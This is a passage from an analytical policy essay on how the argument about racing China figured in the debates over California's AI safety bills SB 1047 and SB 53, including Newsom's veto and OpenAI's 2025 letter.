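Wiener's other main reply was that the large laboratories had already committed to the testing the bill would require. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a research institute, traced this argument to voluntary commitments that companies made to the White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024. In his *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), addressed to Lofgren, Wiener added that he had rejected a licensing system, although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recommended one to the Senate. In his answer to OpenAI, he remarked that the company had not criticised "a single provision of the bill" in its letter.

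If this is right, it undermines premise 2, the claim that the bill would slow American developers down or drive them away. A company that already tests its models loses little time when testing becomes mandatory.

Anthropic's view is better evidence on this than Wiener's, because Anthropic would have had to comply with the bill. In a July letter, Anthropic declined to support the bill as it stood, proposed amendments, and said it was proud to contribute to "the United States' competitive edge in AI". On 21 August, after the legislature had adopted some of its proposals, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom in a letter that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. The letter, which Nidumolu quoted in a Reuters report, also said that Anthropic's fear that the bill would hinder innovation had been "greatly reduced". But Anthropic had already published a safety policy,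 so complying would have been easier for it than for a competitor starting from nothing.

The bill also went beyond companies' promises to test their models by adding annual audits, a 72-hour reporting deadline and possible lawsuits by the Attorney General. Wiener said of the lawsuits that developers already faced wider liability, because ordinary tort law lets anyone harmed by a model sue. Andreessen Horowitz objected that contracts between developers and users often rule out negligence claims for purely economic loss. That is a fair point about customers, but it has little force for the harms SB 1047 addressed, since the victims of a biological attack would have no contract with the developer.

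If companies would have kept their promises anyway, the bill would have added little safety. Wiener replied that voluntary commitments "may shift and change as companies change leadership and face new competitive pressures". That is plausible, but it implies that the law matters most when a company wants to drop a promise in order to move faster, perhaps because it fears a Chinese rival. The bill would then delay companies most when the race was close. Supporters needed to argue that testing was worth the delay even then, and Wiener's replies don't make that argument.

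### Who described the bill accurately?

Supporters put much of their effort into correcting opponents' claims about the bill's text. In a July letter, Wiener answered Y Combinator's claim about jail by explaining that perjury means knowingly making a false statement under oath, so an honest mistake about a model would not count. Andreessen Horowitz replied that company officers would have to swear to uncertain judgments about risk, which would deter them even if few were ever charged.

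Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), a commentary published two days before the veto, mostly sided with Wiener. It found that opponents had misstated what perjury means, how certain developers had to be about safety, and how far the bill covered small companies. It was more sympathetic to their objection to the "kill switch". A June amendment limited the duty to shut down derivatives, including unmodified copies, to those the developer controlled, but the duty to shut down "a covered model" had no such limit. Until the August amendments, a reader could therefore reasonably have concluded that the duty extended to models already given away.

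*Lies and deception*, an article co-written by the journalist Garrison Lovely, made a harsher case against Andreessen Horowitz. The firm had said that developers would have to prove that their models "can't possibly" be used for hazardous purposes. The bill at the time asked for "reasonable assurance" and stated that this did not mean certainty. The article also argued that such claims gained credibility as better-respected people repeated them. One of its examples was Fei-Fei Li, who attacked the shutdown duty in *Fortune* without disclosing that Andreessen Horowitz had invested in her company. The firm did not respond to a request for comment.

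Wiener also made at least one mistake. He wrote in July that the Attorney General could sue "if and only if" a developer neglected its duties and a catastrophe followed. According to Brookings, the bill at that stage let the Attorney General sue over negligent safety practices before any harm. In August, at Anthropic's request, the legislature narrowed this to cases where critical harm had occurred or was imminent. Brookings thought the change greatly weakened the bill's protection. The change would also have reduced the burden on developers, which is relevant to the race argument.

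None of these corrections addressed the claim that SB 1047 would let China take the lead. Wiener, Brookings and Lovely compared opponents' statements with the bill's text, but the claim about China was a forecast. To rebut it, they would have needed evidence about the pace of AI development in both countries.

### What did supporters mean by national security?

Senator Scott Wiener answered OpenAI's national security point on the day of its letter. In his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), he said that testing models for catastrophic harm "can only strengthen our national security". He agreed that Congress would ideally act but doubted that it would.

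He had explained the security argument more fully to Lofgren ten days earlier, saying that advanced models might help someone create a new pathogen or carry out a cyberattack that shut down the electric grid or the banking system. He cited Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who expected models to soon be able to create novel pathogens and said there was no current defence against them. He also quoted Susan Rice, a former national security adviser, who had warned against leaving such decisions to Silicon Valley companies "without constraint".

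For Wiener, national security meant protection from mass-casualty attacks, whoever carried them out. OpenAI's letter was at least partly about keeping an advantage over other countries. A safety test could serve the first aim and set back the second, for example by delaying a model that the armed forces wanted, so "can only strengthen" is too strong. Premise 4 compares the bill's risks and benefits. Wiener argued that the bill would make a catastrophe less likely and that the catastrophe would be very bad, but he did not weigh this against the harm of losing a lead to China.

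He was also not definite about how soon the danger would arrive. In May, he wrote in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (2024) that the most powerful models of the day lacked the hazardous capabilities, that the next generation would probably lack them too, and that perhaps no model would ever have them. By August he was citing reports that models were rapidly approaching a dangerous level of skill with biological weapons. Either view could justify a bill about future models, but the bill's expected benefit is much larger under the second.

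Wiener attached two endorsements to his reply to OpenAI. The first came from Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general who had directed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. Payment Expert's *CA Senator defends 'highly reasonable' SB 1047 AI bill against OpenAI concerns* reproduces his statement. Shanahan said the bill continued the work of President Biden's executive order on AI and dealt practically with "the most dangerous, near-term potential risks to civil society and national security." He hoped it would help balance American innovation with protecting the country.

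His support is some evidence that the bill would not have damaged American defence, since his job had been to bring AI into the armed forces. But he didn't estimate how the bill would affect the pace of AI development, and he didn't mention China.

The other endorsement came from Andrew Weber, a former Assistant Secretary of Defense for nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes. He was the former official who raised the danger of theft by adversaries when Senator Scott Wiener's office announced the bill in February. His reason was narrower than Shanahan's and bears more directly on competition with China.

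### Which provisions could have helped against China?

The bill's cybersecurity duty has the clearest connection to the race with China, because preventing the theft of a model preserves its developer's lead. But a determined intelligence service might still have stolen a model, and the duty would not have helped preserve a lead in open-weight models.

Weber came close to making the link with China in a warning about adversaries. Wiener's letters replying to Andreessen Horowitz, Lofgren and OpenAI dealt mostly with testing and shutdown. They left out theft, even though the bill's protections against it were an answer to fears about a foreign rival.

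SB 1047's identity checks on customers of large computing clusters could also have served national security. The federal government had restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but a Chinese company could still rent time on such chips in an American data centre. Under the bill, an operator would have had to assess whether a customer renting enough capacity intended to train a covered model. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that operators would also need to be able to shut down the resources a customer was using to train such a model.

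Such checks would have made it harder for a Chinese developer to secretly train a frontier model on American machines. They would not have stopped it from renting the machines openly, because the bill did not require operators to turn away foreign customers. The connection with China is an inference, because the bill's supporters did not name China when they explained the checks. In his open letter in May, Wiener said the purpose was to keep "malicious actors" from gaining access by deception, and the sponsors' guide to the bill, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, gave the purpose as preventing dangerous misuse. Brookings came closer by describing the checks as applying to "exports of cloud computing resources", but it did not name China either.

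CalCompute, the planned public computing cluster, was the part of the bill meant to speed up AI development. It would have given start-ups and academic researchers cheap access to computing power, which most of them lacked. Over some years, this could have strengthened the country's position by producing more trained researchers and more American open models. The cluster would also have partly addressed Li's complaint about universities.

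Supporters connected CalCompute with AI leadership only in general terms. The sponsors' guide said it would help California remain "the world leader in AI innovation", while Wiener explained it in May by saying that large companies had priced others out. CalCompute was also a weak argument for the rest of the bill, because the legislature could have created it without imposing any duties on developers. Gandhi pointed out that the members of Congress who urged a veto said they supported the cluster. It would also have taken time to build, since the guide describes the bill as starting "a process to create" it.

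### Did other supporters talk about China?

SB 1047's supporters mostly did not answer the China race argument. The Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) listed Elon Musk among them. In a short post that August, Musk said California should probably pass the bill, comparing it to the regulation of any other product or technology that might endanger the public. About 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also backed it. In the passage quoted in Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024), they warned that the most powerful models might soon pose severe risks.

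*Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, a release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, quoted Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped to found modern AI. He said that the risks called for "legislation with real teeth" and that California was a natural place to start because the technology had taken off there. The release also cited the research standing of Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, and his *Fortune* article supporting the bill. Of the three sponsoring organisations, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode Justice stressed protection from harm in their statements, while Economic Security California Action wanted to hold large technology companies accountable. None of them mentioned China. When the bill reached Newsom, another release from Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, added a survey in which 73 percent of AI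 researchers expressed substantial or extreme concern about AI falling into the hands of "dangerous groups". That phrase could cover a hostile government but suggests terrorists.

AnnaLee Saxenian, a Berkeley professor who studies Silicon Valley's economy, came closest to making a race argument in support of the bill. Gandhi quoted her as saying that balanced regulation would "reinforce Silicon Valley's advantage over the rest of the world". In the quoted passage, she said that the burden of compliance would be small but did not explain how regulation would add to the advantage. Gandhi also called the estimated cost of compliance relatively low but did not give the estimate.

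Supporters did not dispute premise 1. Nobody on Wiener's side argued that the American lead was too large for a short delay to matter, or that the lead depended more on chips and electricity than on a state law. They may have kept quiet about China because their opponents seldom raised it, or because they thought a debate about the race would favour the other side. They concentrated on premise 2, and had a reasonable case that the amended bill would burden large developers little, though they did not estimate how much delay it would cause.

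Supporters had less to say about premise 3, the claim that Chinese developers would escape the burden. Wiener read the bill as covering only developers that did business in California, and he never asked whether China imposed comparable duties. Supporters also did not answer the worry, which CCIA and its partners repeated in August, that American companies would be less able to defend against dangerous models from abroad. The bill's cybersecurity duty partly addressed this worry, since a hostile government could obtain a dangerous model by stealing an American one, but it would have done nothing about a model that a Chinese laboratory built itself.

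## Did the China argument bring about the veto?

Governor Newsom did not mention China when he vetoed SB 1047 or in any of his reported remarks on the bill. Governors don't have to give all their reasons, so the China race argument may still have influenced him. But the evidence that it did is only indirect, and most of it fits other explanations better.

### The veto message

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, began with a neutral description of the bill and then turned to the industry it would regulate. He wrote that California was home to "32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies" and that it led because of its universities, workforce and intellectual freedom. He then wrote that he took seriously "the responsibility to regulate this industry", without warning at this point that the state could lose its lead. He also praised other AI bills that the legislature had sent him that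 year, on risks such as deepfakes, loss of privacy and threats to infrastructure.

His main objection was to the threshold. He said a key question was whether the law should select models by their cost and computation or by the risks they actually pose. He wrote that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to a large model even for basic uses, regardless of whether it worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data.

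Newsom only briefly mentioned the harm the bill might do to innovation. He wrote that it might end up "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement in favor of the public good", and near the end he warned against "unnecessarily thwarting the promise of this technology". Both phrases could reflect a worry about China, but they describe a loss to the public, and he did not suggest that anyone else would gain.

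Newsom came closest to the subject of China when he discussed national security. He disagreed with people who said that California had no role in "regulating potential national security implications of this technology". He thought a California-only approach might well be warranted, especially if Congress did nothing, as long as it was based on evidence. Lofgren, Eshoo and OpenAI had brought up China to argue that frontier AI was a matter for the federal government. Newsom rejected that conclusion, whatever he thought of their remarks about China.

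Newsom's veto message uses the word "race" once, in "as we race to regulate a technology still in its infancy", which describes a race between regulators and the technology. News coverage sometimes added the global race. *California Gov. Newsom vetoes AI safety bill that divided Silicon Valley*, an NPR report on Michigan Public, said he had noted that the rules could burden the state's leading companies "as Silicon Valley competes in the global AI race". Those words are the reporter's, though a reader could easily take them for Newsom's.

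### Where does the figure of 32 come from?

Newsom took the figure from a *Forbes* list, according to PCMag's *California Governor Vetoes AI Safety Bill for Only Targeting Large Models*. The list must be Forbes' *The AI 50 2024* (2024), published that April, because exactly 32 of its 50 companies had their headquarters in California. Of the other 18, seven were elsewhere in the United States, eleven were in Canada, Europe or Australia, and none were in China.

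The *Forbes* list doesn't show who is ahead in a race with China. *Forbes* considered only privately held companies, which excluded Google, Meta and Nvidia, and chose from about 1,900 submissions based on business promise and technical use of AI. Companies had to apply, so the absence of Chinese firms may only mean that they didn't. The list also covers the whole AI business, including a maker of defence hardware and an app for transcribing medical conversations.

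The figure is also a poor measure of what SB 1047 put at risk. The bill covered a new model only if a single training run cost more than $100 million, and twelve of the 32 Californian companies had raised less than that in total. Few of the 32 could have expected to train a covered model soon.

The California governor's office used versions of this figure before and after the veto. Its *Governor Newsom Signs Executive Order to Prepare California* (2023) put the number at 35 of the top 50. The number was 32 again in March 2025, in the office's *ICYMI* (2025), where Newsom linked the technology industry to the state's rank as the world's fifth-largest economy. By December 2025 it was 33, in a list headed "California's innovation economy dominates" in the office's *Trump's AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation* (2025). The figure was a stock line about the strength of the state's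 economy, and Newsom used it in the veto message much as he used it elsewhere.

### What did Newsom say before and after the veto?

The remark that best supports the view that the China argument brought about the veto came four months earlier. On 29 May 2024, eight days after the Senate first passed SB 1047, Newsom spoke at an AI summit his administration organised in San Francisco with Stanford and Berkeley. *California governor holds 'fireside chat' about AI* (Courthouse News) quoted him as saying, "I don't want to cede this space to other states or other countries". *Gavin Newsom warns against perils of over-regulating AI* (White 2024, Politico) reported that he added that over-regulation could put California in a perilous position.

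This has the form of a race argument, since he gave losing a lead to rivals as a reason for restraint. But he mentioned other states first and did not say which countries he meant. He was also talking about AI legislation in general, when dozens of bills were before the legislature.

At the same event, Newsom heard a more national version of the worry from Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford professor who later wrote against SB 1047. Courthouse News reported that her top concern was America's leadership in AI. She also criticised a bill that would regulate models by size, saying it might hurt smaller developers and protect big companies. She did not name the bill in the report, but the description fits SB 1047.

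Newsom made his best-known comments on the bill on 17 September at Dreamforce, the annual conference of the software company Salesforce. He appeared with Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive and the godfather of Newsom's oldest child. *TODAY* (2024), the governor's office's announcement of the event, listed AI, climate change and "California's business climate" among the topics.

*Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect' of AI Bill* (Bloomberg, 2024) quotes Newsom telling an audience, "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that". He said signing the wrong bills over a few years could have a profound effect, which Bloomberg took to mean an effect on the state's competitiveness. He was weighing which AI risks were demonstrable and which were hypothetical, and he described some of the other AI bills awaiting his signature as "more surgical". Fortune (2024) reported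 that he was worried about SB 1047's "outsized impact" and "the chilling effect, particularly in the open source community".

The Los Angeles Times article *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) quoted Newsom as saying that he wanted to "maintain our dominance" but also felt a deep responsibility to address the more extreme fears about AI, which he said many of its strongest promoters shared. In an interview at the conference, he described standing backstage while two leaders in the field argued over whether he should sign. He told the paper that a bill like this came along rarely and that "it depends on who the last person on the call was".

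The last remark might have been a joke, but it is a reason to be cautious about every explanation that follows. If Newsom really was undecided in mid-September, the deciding argument may have been one he heard in private.

On the day of the veto, the California governor's office said in *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024) that the bill fell short of "a flexible, comprehensive solution" to catastrophic risks. The release named Li and two other experts who would help the state develop better safeguards. It repeated the figure of 32 and did not mention China.

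### What would show that the argument mattered?

Four kinds of evidence would support the claim that the China race argument influenced Newsom: a statement from him that it did, timing that fits, a decision with the features one would expect if the argument were his reason, and other explanations that fit worse. None of these is decisive alone. Politicians give reasons that are not their real ones, and people often make an argument at the right time without any effect.

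On the first point, the only evidence is the phrase "other countries" from May. Newsom's silence otherwise is stronger evidence than silence usually is, because he had little reason to hide this motive. Politicians hide that they gave in to lobbyists or protected their careers, but many voters share the wish to keep the United States ahead of China. If Newsom had found the argument convincing, he could have said so at little political risk. The best counterargument is that he kept quiet because he wanted California to keep its power to regulate AI, and talk of a contest between nations would have helped those who wanted to leave the matter to Congress. That is possible, but none of his reported statements support it.

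The timing is only weak evidence that the China argument brought about the veto. Most of the public statements that named China came in August, shortly before Newsom had to decide, but opponents were making all their other objections in the same weeks. Newsom had also warned against over-regulation in May, two months before Andreessen Horowitz wrote to Wiener that Chinese companies were catching up. That letter may have strengthened Newsom's worry, but it can't have caused it.

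The content of the veto decision fits the China argument less well. A governor who feared that delay would help China should want lighter duties on American developers, or want to leave the subject to Washington. But Newsom criticised the bill for leaving out smaller models, said that California would not abandon its responsibility, and called for "severe consequences for bad actors". A bill that followed his veto message literally would have covered more American companies. His choice of Li as an adviser does fit the argument, because she had written that SB 1047 would harm innovation in the United States, as Fortune (2024) noted on the day of the veto. But her published case against the bill was mostly about students, universities and open models.

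The opponents who celebrated the veto didn't credit the China argument either. Marc Andreessen, whose firm had warned on its campaign site that China would take the lead, thanked Newsom for siding with "California Dynamism, economic growth, and freedom to compute", according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024). Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who opposed the bill, wrote "We won!" in a letter to his readers, *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, and described the result as a narrow escape for open source. Pelosi thanked Newsom for helping small entrepreneurs and academics. They may not have known what persuaded him, but people who believe their argument won usually mention it.

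### How well do the other explanations fit?

**Concern for the state's economy and tax revenue** fits best as an explanation for the veto. Newsom said repeatedly, months before the veto and again days before it, that he wanted to preserve California's dominance, and he put the size of the state's industry near the top of the veto message. Todd O'Boyle of Chamber of Progress, an industry group that opposed the bill, told the Los Angeles Times that Newsom was "very mindful" of how many of his constituents worked in technology, and that the industry was critical to the state budget and the social services it pays for. Lorena Gonzalez, the leader of the California Labor Federation and a critic of Newsom's, described the same motive. She said that "his favorite word is 'innovation'" and that he believed even smart regulation got in the way of going fast.

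Another veto that weekend supports the same conclusion. On the Saturday, Newsom announced that he had vetoed a Teamsters-backed bill to require a human operator in heavy autonomous trucks. According to the Los Angeles Times, he said that California had to balance its strong protections for workers with its status as a leader in technological innovation. Fear of falling behind China in frontier models is no reason to veto a bill about truck drivers, so Newsom's concern for the state's technology industry evidently could lead him to veto a bill without that fear.

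Newsom did not always side with the industry. He signed 17 AI bills in the 30 days before the veto, and that year he also signed a law limiting "addictive feeds" for children, which Chamber of Progress had opposed. He could still have vetoed SB 1047 out of concern for the state's economy if he expected it to cost the industry more than those laws would.

**Start-ups and open source.** At Dreamforce, Newsom said he feared a chilling effect most in the open-source community. Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, told Roll Call that he shared Lofgren's worry that developers could be held liable for what others did with their models. The China argument was also most specific about open source, where Ion Stoica predicted that Chinese models would overtake American ones. Newsom might have had something like that in mind, but his reported remarks did not connect open source to China, and the governor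 of a state full of start-ups has plenty of other reasons to care about open source.

Newsom mentioned neither open source nor start-ups in his veto message, which weakens this explanation. He even complained that the bill ignored smaller models, the kind smaller developers tend to build. He either changed his mind in twelve days or gave different reasons to different audiences.

Newsom's language resembles that of eight California Democrats in Congress who had asked for a veto in August. They wrote that methods for understanding AI risks were "still in their infancy" and that the bill put "hypothetical existential risks" ahead of demonstrable ones such as misinformation and deepfakes. Newsom drew the same contrast between hypothetical and demonstrable risks at Dreamforce, and in his veto message he wrote of a technology "still in its infancy" and of "demonstrable risks to public safety".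 Such phrases were common in the debate, so the overlap doesn't prove that he got them from the letter. But it suggests that if he took anything from the letter, it was the complaint that the bill lacked evidence.

Both sides lobbied Newsom's office. Google and Facebook spent nearly $800,000 between January and June on lobbying the state about SB 1047 and dozens of other policies, according to the Los Angeles Times. More than half a dozen technology executives and investors had each given over $100,000 to Newsom's campaign against his recall. More than 125 actors, directors and other entertainers signed a letter in favour of the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, blamed the veto on the "enduring power and influence" of a rich industry.

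Lobbying is a way of delivering arguments, including the China argument, so it is not quite a rival explanation for the veto. A lobbyist who reached Newsom by telephone might have talked about jobs, campaign money or China. If anyone did press the China argument on him effectively, they probably did it through this kind of lobbying, which would have left little trace in the public record.

**National ambitions.** Many people expected Newsom to run for president one day, and KQED's *California Blinks* reported that some wondered whether he wanted to avoid making enemies among those profiting from AI. There is no direct evidence for this, and the bill's popularity counts against this explanation. In an AI Policy Institute poll, 62 percent of respondents supported SB 1047 and 25 percent opposed it. But few voters cared much about the subject, so an ambitious politician might reasonably have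 worried more about donors than about the polls.

Newsom's objection to the threshold is a plausible reason for the veto because he stated it himself and had heard Li raise doubts about size thresholds in May. But it fits badly with what he did. He said he had offered amendments to the truck bill before vetoing it, whereas Wiener said the governor's office had not engaged with him while SB 1047 went through the legislature. A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same compute threshold and puts most of its duties on the largest companies. The experts he had convened might have changed his mind in between, but more likely he was willing to accept a threshold when the duties attached to it were light.

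### How did others read the veto?

Senator Scott Wiener said that Newsom's criticisms contradicted one another. In his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, he summed them up as the claim that the bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". He called the suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd", and said he would have welcomed the governor's comments while there was still time to amend the text. Wiener was not neutral, but the contradiction he pointed to is real. He offered no theory of Newsom's motives and did not mention China.

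Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI and supported the bill, did not believe that Newsom would have signed a more comprehensive one. He thought the veto came from worry about the effect on industry and innovation, successful lobbying, Newsom's presidential ambitions, or some combination of these. Mowshowitz was angry about the veto and assumed the worst of Newsom, so his certainty deserves somewhat less weight. His list is still informative because he had followed the arguments over the bill closely and did not include China.

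He also pointed out that on Polymarket, a site where people bet on events, the chance that Newsom would sign fell from 46 to 20 percent on the day of the Dreamforce talk. Bettors evidently thought Newsom's worries about California's dominance and open source made a veto more likely. Share prices of the large technology companies hardly moved that day or after the veto, which Mowshowitz took as a sign that SB 1047 would not have done the industry much harm. That may be so, but Newsom could still have believed that the bill would do serious harm.

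Dean Ball, a policy analyst on the other side of the debate, thought a veto was obviously coming once Newsom spoke of a chilling effect. He suspected that Newsom had timed the announcement for a San Francisco 49ers football game so that few people would notice. But he believed Newsom meant at least part of the veto message. Mowshowitz quoted him as warning that Newsom's preference for regulating particular uses of AI could lead to rules that burdened every business using it. On Ball's reading, Newsom was not especially afraid of slowing the American industry, since regulating uses could easily slow it more than SB 1047 would have.

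Thad Kousser, a political scientist at the University of California San Diego, gave KQED a more sympathetic account. He said that few people in Sacramento could predict what the bill would do to the industry, and that with so many companies calling it dangerous, perhaps they decided to "err on the side of caution". He also thought Newsom would have considered how people would judge him in five or ten years.

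Kousser's account is the most compatible with the China argument having had some influence, as one warning among many. Newsom could have been swayed by the number of warnings without accepting any particular one. If so, opponents gained something by repeating one another, and perhaps no single argument was decisive. But the China argument would then have contributed only a little, because so few of the warnings mentioned China.

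### Was he afraid of Texas or of China?

Newsom combined two fears that lead to different conclusions in the phrase "other states or other countries". If a company moves to Texas, California loses but the country does not. If American developers fall behind Chinese ones, the whole country loses. The first fear is a reason for a governor to avoid being stricter than other states, while the second would count just as much against a strict federal law.

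Almost all of Newsom's other remarks fit the first argument. He talked about "our dominance" as the governor of California, at an event meant to cover the state's business climate, and cited a list on which California was competing with New York, Toronto, London and Paris. His position depends largely on companies being able to move to another state or a friendly country, and it would make sense even if China had no AI industry.

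The people pressing Newsom also talked mostly about California. *California governor vetoes bill to create first-in-nation AI safety measures*, an Associated Press report published by ABC News, summed up the critics' case with the phrase "kill California tech", which also appeared in the Y Combinator founders' letter. The threat to leave still seemed to work after the veto. In November 2025, the Los Angeles Times article *STATE YIELDS ON AI LAWS* (Wong, 2025) reported that technology companies had spent the year telling California's politicians that they would leave unless the state backed down from restrictive AI rules. Activists told Wong that the tactic seemed to have succeeded, because some politicians had weakened or dropped their proposals.

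The two fears can still reinforce each other, because a governor who already worries about losing companies to Texas will be more receptive to the argument that the national interest is also at stake. That argument may have made Newsom more comfortable with his decision. Notes of his calls in September 2024, or his staff's recollections, could show whether anyone made it to him. On the public evidence, he had enough reason to veto SB 1047 without thinking about China.

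## How was China invoked for and against SB 53?

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, China, released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, thirteen days after Senator Wiener introduced SB 53. The open-weight model came close to the best American models at mathematics and programming, apparently at a much lower cost. Anyone arguing that the race was close now had far better evidence than in 2024, when Andreessen Horowitz relied on one newspaper article.

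For almost half a year, though, SB 53 contained little that opponents could use that evidence against. Wiener first amended the bill on 27 February, according to FastDemocracy (2025), a bill-tracking service. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53* (2025) shows that in April the bill still dealt only with a public computing cluster and whistleblower protection, and it is hard to see how either could make the United States lose its lead. Wiener added duties to publish safety documents and report incidents only in the amendments of 8 July.

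### Who used DeepSeek, and for what?

In a July letter about the amended bill, the California Chamber of Commerce and several technology trade groups argued that it was a mistake to regulate developers by size. They wrote that DeepSeek had shown that many small companies could build "hugely influential and potentially risky models". The letter appears in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for a hearing on 16 July.

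CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet, another trade association, repeated the point in a September letter. The letter appears in the staff's later analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), prepared for the 11 September hearing. The groups took the example, and most of the wording, from the working group report, which cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's size.

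In their letters, the trade groups treated DeepSeek as a source of danger rather than as a rival. They complained that SB 53, a bill meant to prevent catastrophes, would miss companies like it. Taken at face value, that is a reason to regulate more developers. CCIA had argued differently in 2024, when it warned that SB 1047 would let "other countries" dominate AI. The groups came closer to a race argument when they added that SB 53 would impose "significant costs" on responsible developers while ignoring small, malicious models, but they did not say that the bill would help DeepSeek catch up or benefit other Chinese companies.

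The trade groups were right that the bill departed from the working group's advice, since Wiener agreed in July to add a revenue threshold. But they overstated the resulting gap in September when they said the bill covered powerful models "only if" the developer had revenue of at least $500 million. Smaller developers above the compute threshold still had to publish a short report and notify the state of safety incidents. Dropping the revenue threshold would probably not have brought in DeepSeek, which was famous for needing relatively little computation. The groups also disliked the compute threshold and wanted the law to select models by their capabilities. Even with a capability test, California would have had to enforce its law against a company based in Hangzhou, and the groups did not explain how.

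The trade groups also objected on security grounds. In July they compared publishing a developer's cybersecurity practices to a bank posting its camera locations and guard routines online. Legislators then changed the bill so that developers would send the state's Office of Emergency Services only confidential summaries of their assessments of the risks from models in internal use. The groups replied that "cybercriminals, foreign adversaries, or bad actors" might obtain the summaries.

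This argument reverses one that Wiener's side made in 2024, that security rules protect the American lead. A government office holding sensitive information about every leading laboratory would be an attractive target, but the summaries would not contain model weights, which a rival would most want to steal. The bill also exempted the summaries from the state's public records law and required the office to limit access to staff with a specific need to know.

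Supporters could have made more of DeepSeek. The company released R1 when no state had a law like SB 53 in force, so the lack of such laws had evidently not kept Chinese developers far behind. Yet the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, did not mention DeepSeek in the letter that the committee's staff quoted in July, nor did Anthropic in the letter they quoted in September.

The staff listed R1 as an example of a modern frontier model, alongside OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.0 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That comes close to conceding premise 1, that the race is close enough for small delays to matter, but they drew no conclusion from it. They also wrote that "the race is on" to build AI that matches humans at almost all mental tasks, but they were describing a race between companies, and they cited predictions by the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic.

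### What did OpenAI ask Newsom for?

OpenAI made the most direct China race argument of the SB 53 debate. In a letter to Newsom dated 11 August, Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, asked California to accept other governments' safety arrangements in place of its own (Lehane 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). He did not name SB 53, but he referred to requirements "being contemplated in California" while the legislature was considering the bill.

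Under his proposal, the state would treat a developer as complying with its rules if the developer had signed a parallel framework, such as the European Union's Code of Practice, or made "a safety-oriented agreement" with a relevant federal agency, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The code is a voluntary guide to meeting developers' duties under the EU's AI Act, and CAISI evaluates models for capabilities relevant to national security. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the code and had committed to working with CAISI, so it would have qualified immediately.

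Near the end, Lehane wrote that companies in the People's Republic of China were "unlikely to abide by US state laws" and would benefit from regulations that burden American competitors "with inconsistent standards". The first claim is premise 3 of the China race argument, that Chinese developers would escape the burden. The second is premise 2, that the rules would slow American developers. He gave no evidence for either.

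Even if Lehane was right that Chinese companies would ignore Californian law, that is no reason to prefer the arrangements he proposed to California's. Chinese companies would be no more likely to volunteer for testing by an American agency, and nothing obliges them to sign a European code. An American developer that followed the code would face requirements that a Chinese rival outside the European market could avoid, just as it would under SB 53.

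Lehane's remark about inconsistent standards supports the request better. If a company has to repeat the same work in three formats, the repetition takes time without making anyone safer, and letting one set of documents serve every government would be sensible even if China had no AI industry. But Lehane had also told Newsom that the European code "already creates requirements similar to many being contemplated in California". The more similar the requirements are, the less work SB 53 would add for a company that had signed the code, and the less a Chinese rival could gain. If the requirements differ in important ways, California would lose something by accepting the code instead, and Lehane needed to show that the loss was worth it.

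The federal option is harder to defend. Letting CAISI test its models does not require a company to publish a safety framework, report incidents to the state or protect employees who raise concerns. Under Lehane's wording, almost any safety agreement might have been enough. That would have reduced a developer's burden considerably, but mostly by removing the disclosures that SB 53 was meant to require.

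His best argument, which did not involve China, was that national bodies can carry out tests that need secret information and national security expertise, which a state "simply cannot do". That is a good reason to leave such testing to Washington but a weak objection to SB 53, which required developers to describe their own tests and did not require the state to run any.

### The Space Race and the environmental law

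In one of two comparisons supporting his case, Lehane asked Newsom to imagine the Space Race if California's aerospace industry had faced regulations that "impeded rapid innovation". He thereby assumed the disputed point, that rules like SB 53's would impede innovation. He also left out how much the federal government directed the American side of that race, including by setting exacting requirements for the companies that built its rockets.

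He also warned against creating a "California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) for AI innovation". CEQA, a 1970 law, requires public agencies to study a project's environmental effects before approving it. The comparison was well chosen for a Californian governor, since many people blame the law for the state's housing shortage. But CEQA causes delay because approval must wait for the study and opponents can sue if they consider the study inadequate. SB 53 required no approval, and only the Attorney General could sue for its penalties. The comparison works better as a warning about unintended effects, which is how OpenAI explained it the next day.

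Lehane feared that such a law would leave California "lagging behind other states or even countries". Newsom had expressed almost the same fear in May 2024, also mentioning states first, and Lehane may have been echoing him on purpose. Neither man distinguished a loss for California from a loss for the country.

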